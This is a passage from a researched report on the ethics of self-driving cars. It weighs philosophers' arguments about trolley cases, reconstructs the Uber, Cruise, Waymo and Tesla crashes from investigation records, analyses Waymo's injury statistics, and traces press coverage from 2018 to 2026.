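Product liability lawsuits could lead courts to examine the planner's weights. In many states, a jury considers whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. A victim's lawyer might argue that giving collisions a heavier weight would have prevented the crash, and the company might reply that it would have caused more crashes elsewhere. The jury would have to assess these arguments using evidence from one fatal crash, even though the weights apply to the whole fleet.

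Proving a defect in software is also expensive. A revised EU directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

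## Whether trolley cases tell us anything about driving

Philosophers who write about autonomous vehicles usually reason from invented crashes in which everyone knows what each manoeuvre will do. They disagree mainly about whether such cases can help anyone decide how a real car should drive.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case in a way that both sides could accept. The vehicle has two options, each with known consequences. Each option distributes benefits and burdens among at least two people, and neither satisfies everyone. The car rounding the bend is not in a trolley case by this definition, because it has three options and only estimates of who will die.

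### How a crash differs from a trolley case

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a lorry that leaves its lane and heads for a driverless car carrying five people. A collision would kill all five. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids argue that programming a car for this situation differs in three ways from the choice facing Thomson's bystander at the switch, despite the apparent resemblance.

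The bystander in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, using only a few facts, whereas groups of people decide how to program a car long before any crash and can consider many more facts. Discussions of the trolley also set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash. The bystander also knows what the switch will do, while the people programming a car have to work with risks.

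Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both see a further difference in responsibility. The people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, but on the road one person's recklessness may have caused the danger, and that person may be liable to bear more of it.

*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs 2022) lists eight differences between trolley cases and driving, drawn from the literature. One is that a fleet faces the same choice repeatedly, whereas the bystander throws the switch once. Another is that the outcome depends partly on what other people do, and they may adapt to the car. For example, drivers may block a bridge because they know the car will swerve off the edge.

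The difference in timing matters less than it seems. The bystander in the story has only a moment to decide, but a philosopher can think about the story for years, which is closer to an engineer's position. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that sceptics who call trolley cases unrealistic also have to identify differences that prevent us from drawing conclusions about crashes from our judgements about trolleys. Risk and responsibility are the most plausible candidates.

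### Whether a car could face such a choice

The rarity of trolley cases is, by itself, a weak objection to using them. Even a very rare situation will occur eventually if a fleet drives far enough, and the software will have to respond somehow. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a better objection, which Keeling and Nyholm both discuss. He argues that a car is unlikely to face a dilemma when it is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, and that at speeds where a dilemma could arise, it is unlikely to have enough control to choose whom to hit.

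Rebecca Davnall reaches a similar conclusion from vehicle dynamics in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing that the best response is always an emergency stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its brakes take hold, with one pedestrian 9 metres ahead and another on the pavement. If it brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian ahead at about 25 kilometres an hour. If it swerves without braking, it hits the one on the pavement at close to 50. Swerving while braking would make the braking weaker, because tyres have limited grip and steering uses some of it.

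This argument is convincing when the only danger is the car's own movement. It fails in Nyholm and Smids's example, because the lorry will still hit a car that has stopped in front of it. Brake failure would also rule out an emergency stop, though the same fault might leave the car unable to choose a path.

### What the software chooses between

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that the comparison misdescribes how the software works. She expected driverless cars to use some form of partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without knowing everything about the situation. It works roughly like this:

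1. The software has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible states of the road.
2. For each action, it estimates the total reward it can expect, counting later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, receives new sensor readings and updates its belief.
4. It repeats the process.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software gives a 20% probability that a man at the kerb will step into the road. He then leans forward, which 80% of people do when they are about to step out and 20% do when they aren't. The new probability is:

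(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

A car that plans ten times a second makes thirty decisions in three seconds, such as whether to brake harder, and none of them is much like throwing the switch in a trolley case.

Some planners are simpler than Roff expected. Mosaic's rule-based planner, for example, works with a single predicted future. Much like a trolley case, it treats outcomes as known, but it may have to revise its prediction a moment later.

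Roff also argues that trolley cases would make poor training material. A car that learns from examples might need hundreds or thousands of them. She mentions researchers who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Simulators avoid the need for real crashes, but somebody would still have to specify the right answers, and philosophers haven't agreed on them.

Roff thinks the important ethical decisions are what to reward the software for and how it should trade one objective against another. She thinks trolley cases have no place in these decisions, but Keeling thinks they can help with them.

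### Keeling's defence

Keeling's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a manoeuvre is permissible depends on certain features of it, such as how much harm it causes.
2. Simplified cases can show which features matter.
3. If a feature matters in a simplified case, it also matters in a real crash, unless there is good reason to think otherwise.
4. Real manoeuvres have some of these features.
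5. So trolley cases are relevant to programming cars, even if no car ever faces one.

He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law is accurate enough for many real ones. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but nobody can measure how far a real crash departs from a moral principle the way physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law.

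Keeling's main example is a reply to Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. In the example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous vehicle can brake, letting the motorcyclist slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. If only harm mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter too. This is a good objection to the view that only harm matters, but De Freitas and colleagues made the weaker claim that avoiding harm is the main safety goal.

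Keeling answers the objection about risk by separating two parts of a decision. The software needs a probability for each outcome, and somebody has to decide how good or bad each outcome is. Trolley cases concern only that judgment, which has to be made whether or not the outcomes are certain.

Suppose braking creates a 60% chance that the motorcyclist will kill two pedestrians, while accelerating is certain to kill him. If all deaths count equally, braking leads to 1.2 expected deaths and accelerating leads to 1, so the vehicle accelerates. If killing someone is twice as bad as letting someone die, the motorcyclist's death counts as 2, so the vehicle brakes. The 60% comes from the sensors and prediction software, while thinking about trolley cases might help people decide whether killing is worse than letting die.

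The separation works less well for absolute rules. Someone might conclude from the surgeon case that killing an innocent person is always wrong, however many people it would save. Almost every manoeuvre on a real road has some chance of killing somebody, so this rule would forbid driving unless it allowed risks below a certain level. Nobody can derive the right level from a case in which the outcomes are certain.

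Keeling's third premise is also open to doubt, because features can interact. If the motorcyclist were deliberately riding at the crowd, many people would think it permissible for the vehicle to ram him. His fault therefore seems to change how much the difference between killing and letting die matters, as Dancy would expect. But this example is itself invented, so the interaction is a reason to make invented cases more detailed rather than to stop using them.

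Keeling concedes that there is a decisive objection to using trolley cases as direct inputs to a car's software. Algorithms like Leben's depend on data about how many people are at risk and how likely each is to survive, and they follow explicit rules, whereas much driving software learns from data. But Keeling distinguishes between what makes an action right and the method somebody uses to choose it. A utilitarian, for example, may think that people do more good by being kind than by calculating the consequences of each action. Trolley cases could therefore inform engineers' discussions even if the car's software doesn't use them.

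### Whether to trust the intuitions

Keeling's argument also assumes that our intuitions about particular cases are reliable evidence. Königs doubts this, and presents the trolley problem as a paradox:

1. It is permissible to divert the trolley from five people onto one.
2. It is impermissible to push a heavy man off a footbridge to save five.
3. The two cases don't differ in any morally relevant way.
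4. If two cases don't differ in any morally relevant way, the same verdict applies to both.

An optimist tries to solve the paradox by finding a relevant difference between the cases. Königs thinks decades of failure to find one suggest that our intuitions respond to things that don't matter. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it is wrong to push the man but permissible to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor by throwing a switch, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally.

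Königs answers "No, but yes" to the question of whether the trolley problem is relevant to driverless cars. He argues that the problem offers no direct guidance on how to program them, but that it gives us reason to distrust our intuitions about particular crashes and rely on more general judgements. His examples include that killing is worse than injuring, and that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. He also doubts that the answers people gave to the Moral Machine have much moral significance.

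Königs says that crashes are too different from trolley cases for direct comparison, yet similar enough for the distrust to carry over. These claims are consistent because a direct comparison requires the two cases to match in every morally relevant respect. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, for instance, assumes that we should divert the trolley but still concludes that a car should not swerve if that would put others at risk. The distrust carries over as long as both cases raise the same sort of question. Still, Greene's result is weaker evidence about cars, because it concerns physically pushing someone, which nobody does in a case about a car's software.

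The philosopher Norbert Paulo is more optimistic. Königs, who read Paulo's 2023 paper in manuscript, understands him to think that direct comparisons between trolley cases and driving work in rare situations, and that we can use our intuitions about trolley cases to test principles even if nobody has solved the trolley problem.

General judgements can depend on the wording of the question, as they did in Bigman and Gray's surveys. They also conflict. On the bend, the judgement that it is better to kill fewer people favours mounting the pavement, while the judgement that uninvolved people deserve more protection counts against it. Königs accepts that applying such principles takes skill, but it is hard to see how anyone could decide which should take priority here without consulting an intuition about the case.

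### Dilemmas as tests

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using the Moral Machine, or moral dilemmas in general, as a benchmark. He calls the practice a category mistake, because a dilemma is designed not to have a right answer.

According to LaCroix, philosophers vary a case until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. They can conclude at most that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. LaCroix worries that companies will call a car ethical because it does well on a set of dilemmas, when the score only shows that it agrees with the average respondent.

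His claim about right answers is too sweeping. Nearly everyone agrees that the surgeon must not cut up the healthy patient, and a car that left an empty lane to hit a pedestrian would fail any sensible test. His objection does apply to disputed cases, including many that researchers have put to language models. It also limits what Keeling can prove, because the case of the skidding motorcyclist gives you a reason to reject a theory only if you share Keeling's intuition about it.

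### Whether the comparison is offensive

In a 2023 review of the debate, Nyholm identified three disputes: whether real crashes resemble trolley cases, whether philosophers writing about trolleys have discussed the issues that matter for cars, and whether making the comparison is immoral.

John Harris thinks society should settle life-and-death questions through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Nassim JafariNaimi thinks comparing driving to trolley cases reduces ethics to numbers. The philosopher Allen Wood approvingly cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to choose between using the only lifeboat to save five people or one and asked why there weren't more lifeboats.

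Allison's question is a good one for engineers, who can ask why the car was going so fast on the bend. But they also have to decide what the car will do if slowing down earlier wasn't enough. Bonnefon and his colleagues think studying people's reactions to dilemmas may even be morally required, because people might refuse to use the cars.

JafariNaimi's complaint doesn't apply to the original trolley literature, since Foot and Thomson used their cases to show that the number of lives saved isn't all that matters. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White draw on those early papers to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from those who aren't. The German commission's rules also make this distinction.

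Nyholm concludes that the comparison with trolley cases should be one method among several. He argues that even if the comparison is poor, working out what is wrong with it helps to show what matters in real crashes. That is true, but it is weak support for using the comparison, because examining almost any bad comparison carefully would teach us something.

### Rules for people who disagree

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases are about what one person should do, whereas a society has to choose rules for people who disagree about morals. People who reject a moral theory are unlikely to accept a rule based on it.

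Keeling replies that most people accept laws against murder and theft, which rest partly on moral arguments. He adds that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. He also argues that the problem involves more than combining individual preferences. But according to Nyholm, Himmelreich meant something looser, closer to democratic deliberation in search of what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where people with different religions and philosophies support the same rule, each for their own reasons.

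Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt also take a Rawlsian approach in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021). In Rawls's later work, public reason requires a government to justify basic rules with reasons that citizens with different worldviews could reasonably accept. Suppose a minister bans a manoeuvre because it violates the doctrine of double effect. Even if the doctrine is true, many citizens have no reason to accept it. A better reason for the ban, and one that a Catholic and a utilitarian could both accept, is that people on a pavement are entitled to expect no cars there.

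Keeling's comparison with murder and theft works best for rules that people already support from different moral positions. The ban on weighing lives by personal features, which Germany and the EU have adopted, is fairly close to being such a rule, although surveys disagree about age. People agree much less about whether a car may mount the pavement to save two people. Moral argument can still change their minds, but a philosopher who is sure of the answer has no right to impose it on everyone else.

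### Predicting crashes, testing principles and setting policy

People use trolley cases for at least three purposes, and the objections don't count equally against all of them.

Trolley cases are no use for predicting crashes, because a case with two certain outcomes contains no information about how often cars will face a forced choice, how much control they will have, or what their sensors will miss. Himmelreich, Davnall and Roff are right about this, and Keeling's defence of trolley cases doesn't depend on denying it.

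An imagined crash can test a principle even if it could never happen. Keeling's objection to maximin counts against the rule even if no car ever faces the extreme choice it describes. That choice also involved probabilities, so philosophers can include risk in their examples when a principle depends on it. Königs and LaCroix raise the more serious problem that a test is only as good as the intuition behind it. Their objections weaken tests that rely on disputed or unstable intuitions, but matter much less when nearly everyone gives the same answer however the case is worded.

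Setting policy directly from a trolley case is a mistake because the verdict doesn't account for who caused the danger, how people will adapt to the rule, or what happens when a whole fleet follows it. The verdict also gives citizens who disagree no reason to accept the policy. A principle that has survived testing can still contribute to a policy. For example, a government that wanted to ban cars from mounting pavements could use the case of the bystander on the bend to explain why, but it would also need evidence about real crashes and the legislature's consent.

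## What real crashes and safety records show

Company data and official investigations make it possible to reconstruct a few crashes almost second by second and check whether the software had to choose whom to hit.

### Tempe, 2018

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed her. Software was driving the car, but Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and watch the road. The table follows the official account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

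| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Staying still |
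| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car had plenty of room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact. It was 74 metres away and needed about 29 metres at the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared.

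The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard and to give the operator time to take over. It did not alert her during that second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to do so, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

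Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At the permitted rate, reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, more time than remained before impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

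The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It mentions no one whom earlier braking would have endangered, so the car did not face a choice between victims. The car's perception failed first, and then the limits on braking removed the chance of a slower impact. Uber had still made a value judgement by accepting greater danger in real emergencies in return for fewer false alarms.

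### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) filed a report on the crash with California regulators. The company had commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to write about its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines.

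The woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi had a green light and predicted that she would leave its lane in time. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she walked through the lane. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The robotaxi took about half a second to send a braking command, then hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

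Exponent calculated that to avoid her completely, the robotaxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed. It thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. It also suggests in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the robotaxi would have had to start braking. Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the software should have treated a pedestrian stranded in traffic as a warning, and that California law required the robotaxi to slow down for her.

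The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, then moved off again within a tenth of a second. Its software had lost track of her and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software didn't detect this. The car dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph, until her resistance made a wheel slip and the software stopped the car. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and not moved off again.

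Pulling over usually protects people in a stopped car and the traffic behind it. Here it injured a woman the software had not detected under the car, so the software made no trade-off between her safety and anyone else's. The crash does support one premise of the argument for moral reasoning, that cars will meet situations their designers did not foresee. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". But a car that could reason morally would still have needed to detect her underneath it. A simpler precaution would have been to stay still after any possible collision with a person until a remote worker had checked the cameras.

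Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out when they briefed regulators. They relied on a video, but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and run out between it and a large SUV. Police reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), but the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records minor ones.

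The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked as soon as the girl began to emerge, and hit her at less than 6 mph. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so on these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's car would have.

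Waymo's comparison covers how the car reacted but not how fast it approached. The modelled driver is in "this same situation", which presumably means also arriving at 17 mph, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A 15 mph zone had ended only 12 metres before the point of impact. If the car had braked from 15 mph, at the same place and just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than two seconds to every 100 metres.

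The relevant ethical decision was how much the car should slow down beside parked vehicles that could hide a child. Nothing indicates that it had to choose between the girl and someone else. Its software detected her promptly, so speed matters more here than perception, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

### Vallejo, 2026

There is less evidence about a crash in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. At about 2:35 a.m., a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross a motorway on foot. At least one other vehicle then hit him, and he died. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the driver told police the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla requires the driver to remain in control.

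The highway patrol reviewed the dashcam video and put the car's speed at 70 mph. The car braked and steered left, but its right front corner hit him. The patrol's published account does not establish whether the driver or the software braked and steered, and mentions nobody in the lane to the left whom the swerve might have endangered.

At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres every second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 61 metres to stop, even with no delay before braking. If the driver or the software could have detected the man sooner, perception failed; otherwise, the car was going too fast to stop in the distance available. In either case, nothing so far suggests that the crash involved a choice between victims.

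### How often forced choices arise

None of the four crashes involved a clear forced choice between people. Four crashes are too few to show how often such choices arise, and these became prominent for other reasons. Nobody seems to have published a count of such choices. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, such as intersection, rear-end and pedestrian crashes, but these categories don't show what alternatives the car had.

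Uber's earlier test record provides a little more evidence. According to the NTSB, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In the incident closest to a forced choice, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The human operator took over and steered away, avoiding a head-on crash but hitting and damaging a parked car.

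Waymo's crash figures give a rough upper limit on how often forced choices end in injury. Its cars had about 182 crashes with a reported injury in 271.3 million driverless miles, or one every 1.5 million miles. Most of these were probably not forced choices, since 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. The limit doesn't cover times when the car took a dangerous path but nobody was hurt. Waymo could look for those in its logs, for instance by counting the moments when every path its planner evaluated gave somebody at least a 10% chance of serious injury.

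Even a very low rate of forced choices could matter nationally. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so if every car were driverless and a forced choice arose once every 100 million miles, there would be about 30,000 a year. Engineers would then have good reason to plan for them, although the crashes described here suggest that better tracking, earlier braking and lower speeds would prevent more harm.

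### Injuries per mile

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record, which currently runs to June 2026 and covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes over the whole distance driven.

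| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |

In a September 2026 announcement, Waymo said the difference in the first row meant that at least 841 people avoided injury, assuming one injured person per crash.

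The human figures come from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same cities. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, the researchers raise the human rate for crashes with any injury, but not the rate for serious injuries. Without that correction, the reduction in crashes with any injury would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

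The reduction also varies by city. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco's streets may be much more dangerous, or its police may record a larger share of injuries. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place.

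The company produced these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. But it takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and other researchers can download the data to check the figures. A journal accepted an earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, which found similar reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison is with average drivers, so the advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller.

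Figures for other companies are much less informative. Quinn Emanuel's report called the 2023 crash the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. At the rate in Waymo's comparison, people driving that far would be expected to have about 1.7 crashes that injure a pedestrian, so a single crash is almost no evidence of whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. A crash rate for Tesla's driver assistance would measure the software and the human supervising it together. Barmann reports that two US senators urged regulators in June 2026 not to rely on Tesla's "hand-picked metrics".

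### Why deaths are harder to measure

Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a separate figure for deaths. It lists three such crashes. If that count varies by chance around a true rate, a standard 95% interval puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes in these cities.

About 115 Americans die in crashes each day, according to Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. That is roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.5 over the distance Waymo's cars had driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average human drivers would still have about a one in seven chance of no more than one death over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have about a one in four chance of three or more. (The national rate includes motorways and country roads, so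 the right figure for city streets may be different.)

With so few deaths, the result can also depend on which ones are counted. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include his death if it covered Dallas, while a count of deaths caused by Waymo's driving might not. Adding or removing one death could change a total of three by a third.

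### The cost of delay and the remaining risk

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people hold machines to a standard they do not apply to drivers, and that this leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. When a power cut left Waymo cars stranded at dark junctions in San Francisco in December 2025, news outlets covered it even though nobody was injured, but they did not cover the deaths in ordinary crashes that day.

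If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and halved the deaths in that share, each year of delay would mean about 2,100 more deaths. This is a strong argument for letting a company with a good record expand, but a weaker one for approving driverless cars in general, because Waymo's results don't show that another company's software is safe. Slotkin accepts that the cars are not all the same. Moving too quickly can also cause delay, as it did when Cruise stopped carrying the public for an extended period after the 2023 crash.

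Even if crashes fall on average, some groups, such as cyclists, could bear more of the remaining risk. Waymo's figures show little sign of this for the groups it reports. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have far fewer injury crashes, and together they account for about 13% of the crashes that remain, compared with 20% for human drivers. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear collisions, which fell by 48% and now make up nearly half of the total. The published totals don't separate children from adults or richer neighbourhoods from poorer ones, so some groups could still benefit much less.

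The reply also applies to individuals. Herzberg's family could accept that driverless cars will save thousands of people and still object that Uber's software discarded its record of her movements and then delayed braking. Uber changed both features after she died. A good average safety record does not excuse a danger that a company could easily have removed. A city could welcome robotaxis because of their overall record and still require them to slow to 15 mph when passing lines of parked cars near schools.

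## How public discussion changed from 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, essays and opinion pieces about autonomous vehicles largely turned from imagined dilemmas to crashes, safety records, jobs and streets. The shift is less clear in ordinary news coverage, where researchers who have counted articles find little sign that moral dilemmas ever dominated.

### The Moral Machine and the backlash

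Nature published the results of the Moral Machine experiment on 24 October 2018. MIT Technology Review covered them under the headline "Should a self-driving car kill the baby or the grandma?" and answered that it depends on where you're from. This exaggerated the result, since players in different groups of countries differed mainly in how strongly they preferred to spare the young.

Some academics were already tired of trolley cases, which Roff had called a folly that same year. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) report that scholars later questioned the experiment's methods and its value for programming cars, and that several wanted ethicists to work on something else. But Martinho and colleagues still found the trolley problem in more than half of the 238 scholarly articles they reviewed.

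Veljko Dubljević, who proposed the agent, deed and consequence model, told NC State, his university, that current approaches to the ethics of autonomous vehicles were "a dangerous oversimplification". He later worked on an experiment that asks people about a wider and more realistic range of moral decisions in traffic. NC State's press release about that experiment still referred to the trolley problem in its headline, *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’*.

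The trolley story makes clear to readers that someone at a company decides in advance how a car will respond to people in front of it. But it leaves out most of what determines who gets hurt, such as the car's speed and whether its sensors have detected anyone.

### Ethics in the news before the results

In *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) analysed 254 English-language articles about the ethics of AI, half of them from 2018. They searched for the articles on 11 October 2018, 13 days before the Moral Machine results appeared, so their sample shows what journalists were writing before those results.

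Autonomous vehicles came up in 53 articles, more than any other specific technology. But the most common ethical issues in the whole sample were prejudice (57 articles), privacy (55) and transparency (45). Only 28 articles mentioned an ethical theory or set of principles. Utilitarianism, the main theory behind harm minimisation, appeared in eight, and Asimov's laws, which come from science fiction, appeared in seven.

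Press coverage was calmer than the headlines of 2014 and 2015 suggest. Ouchchy and colleagues rated 173 articles as balanced or neutral, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic. They concluded that coverage was realistic but shallow, and that its recommendations often had little to do with the problems it raised. NC State's *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020) says reporters were doing a good job but had room for improvement.

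The study's search required a term for AI within two words of a term for ethics. It would miss an article about a car choosing between two pedestrians if the article never used such a phrase. The study is therefore better evidence about "AI ethics" as a news topic than about all news coverage of the ethics of self-driving cars.

### Companies and crashes in France

For *Who cares about AVs?* (2022), Lesteven and Thébert collected more than 2,600 French articles and 43,000 tweets from December 2017 to early May 2018. They added 2,236 earlier articles from six national dailies. Those dailies ran almost 1,000 articles on autonomous vehicles in 2017, about fifty times as many as in 2012.

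Almost nine out of ten of the articles named a company or institution involved in the technology, and Google, Tesla, Uber and the carmakers appeared far more often than public bodies. Lesteven and Thébert sorted the most frequent terms into eight themes, including safety, sustainable mobility and the vehicle as a product. Ethics was not one of the eight, which suggests that moral vocabulary was fairly rare.

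The period included the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, so it shows how the press reacts to a crash. Coverage peaked on the second day, had dropped by the third, and rose again on 22 March, when police released a video. Many articles repeated the same news agency text, sometimes in whole paragraphs. A Tesla driver died in another crash that month, but fewer people reacted and journalists seldom connected the two. This coverage appeared more than a year before the NTSB published its full account of Uber's software and its delayed braking, so most French readers heard about the crash before anyone could explain it.

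Lesteven and Thébert counted more tweets around the January 2018 consumer electronics show in Las Vegas (7,685) than around the fatal Uber crash (5,998), although the press ran 106 articles on the crash and only 26 on the show. Many of the trade-show tweets were self-promotion. Fewer than 2% of all the tweets expressed an opinion, and most of the others shared links.

One of those links shows how a forecast can start to sound certain as people share it. The newspaper Les Echos reported a consultancy's estimate that robotaxis could cut new car sales by 32% by 2030. A popular Twitter user changed "could" to "will", and about 130 accounts reposted her version, while the newspaper's own first tweet got eight reposts.

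Stories about companies cover who is building the cars and what they promise, but make it hard to see what the companies have in common or what a city might want from them. Lesteven and Thébert found few articles that compared company strategies, and few terms related to pollution, congestion or the sharing of public space.

### Crashes, cars and buses in Germany

Another group of researchers analyzed 359 articles that five German newspapers and news sites published between May 2017 and October 2018. They scored each article from 0 to 1 for technical detail, and the average was 0.27. The articles used 350 different terms for the vehicles, and 42% gave no indication of how automated the vehicle was. Readers of that 42% could not tell whether a human driver was supposed to be watching the road, which matters a great deal in stories about blame.

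About three-quarters of the articles were neutral in tone. Headlines that took a side were more often negative, while the full articles leaned positive. Headlines became clearly more negative in the two weeks after an accident, but the balance between optimistic and pessimistic arguments did not change. Articles about ethics and safety were among the most pessimistic.

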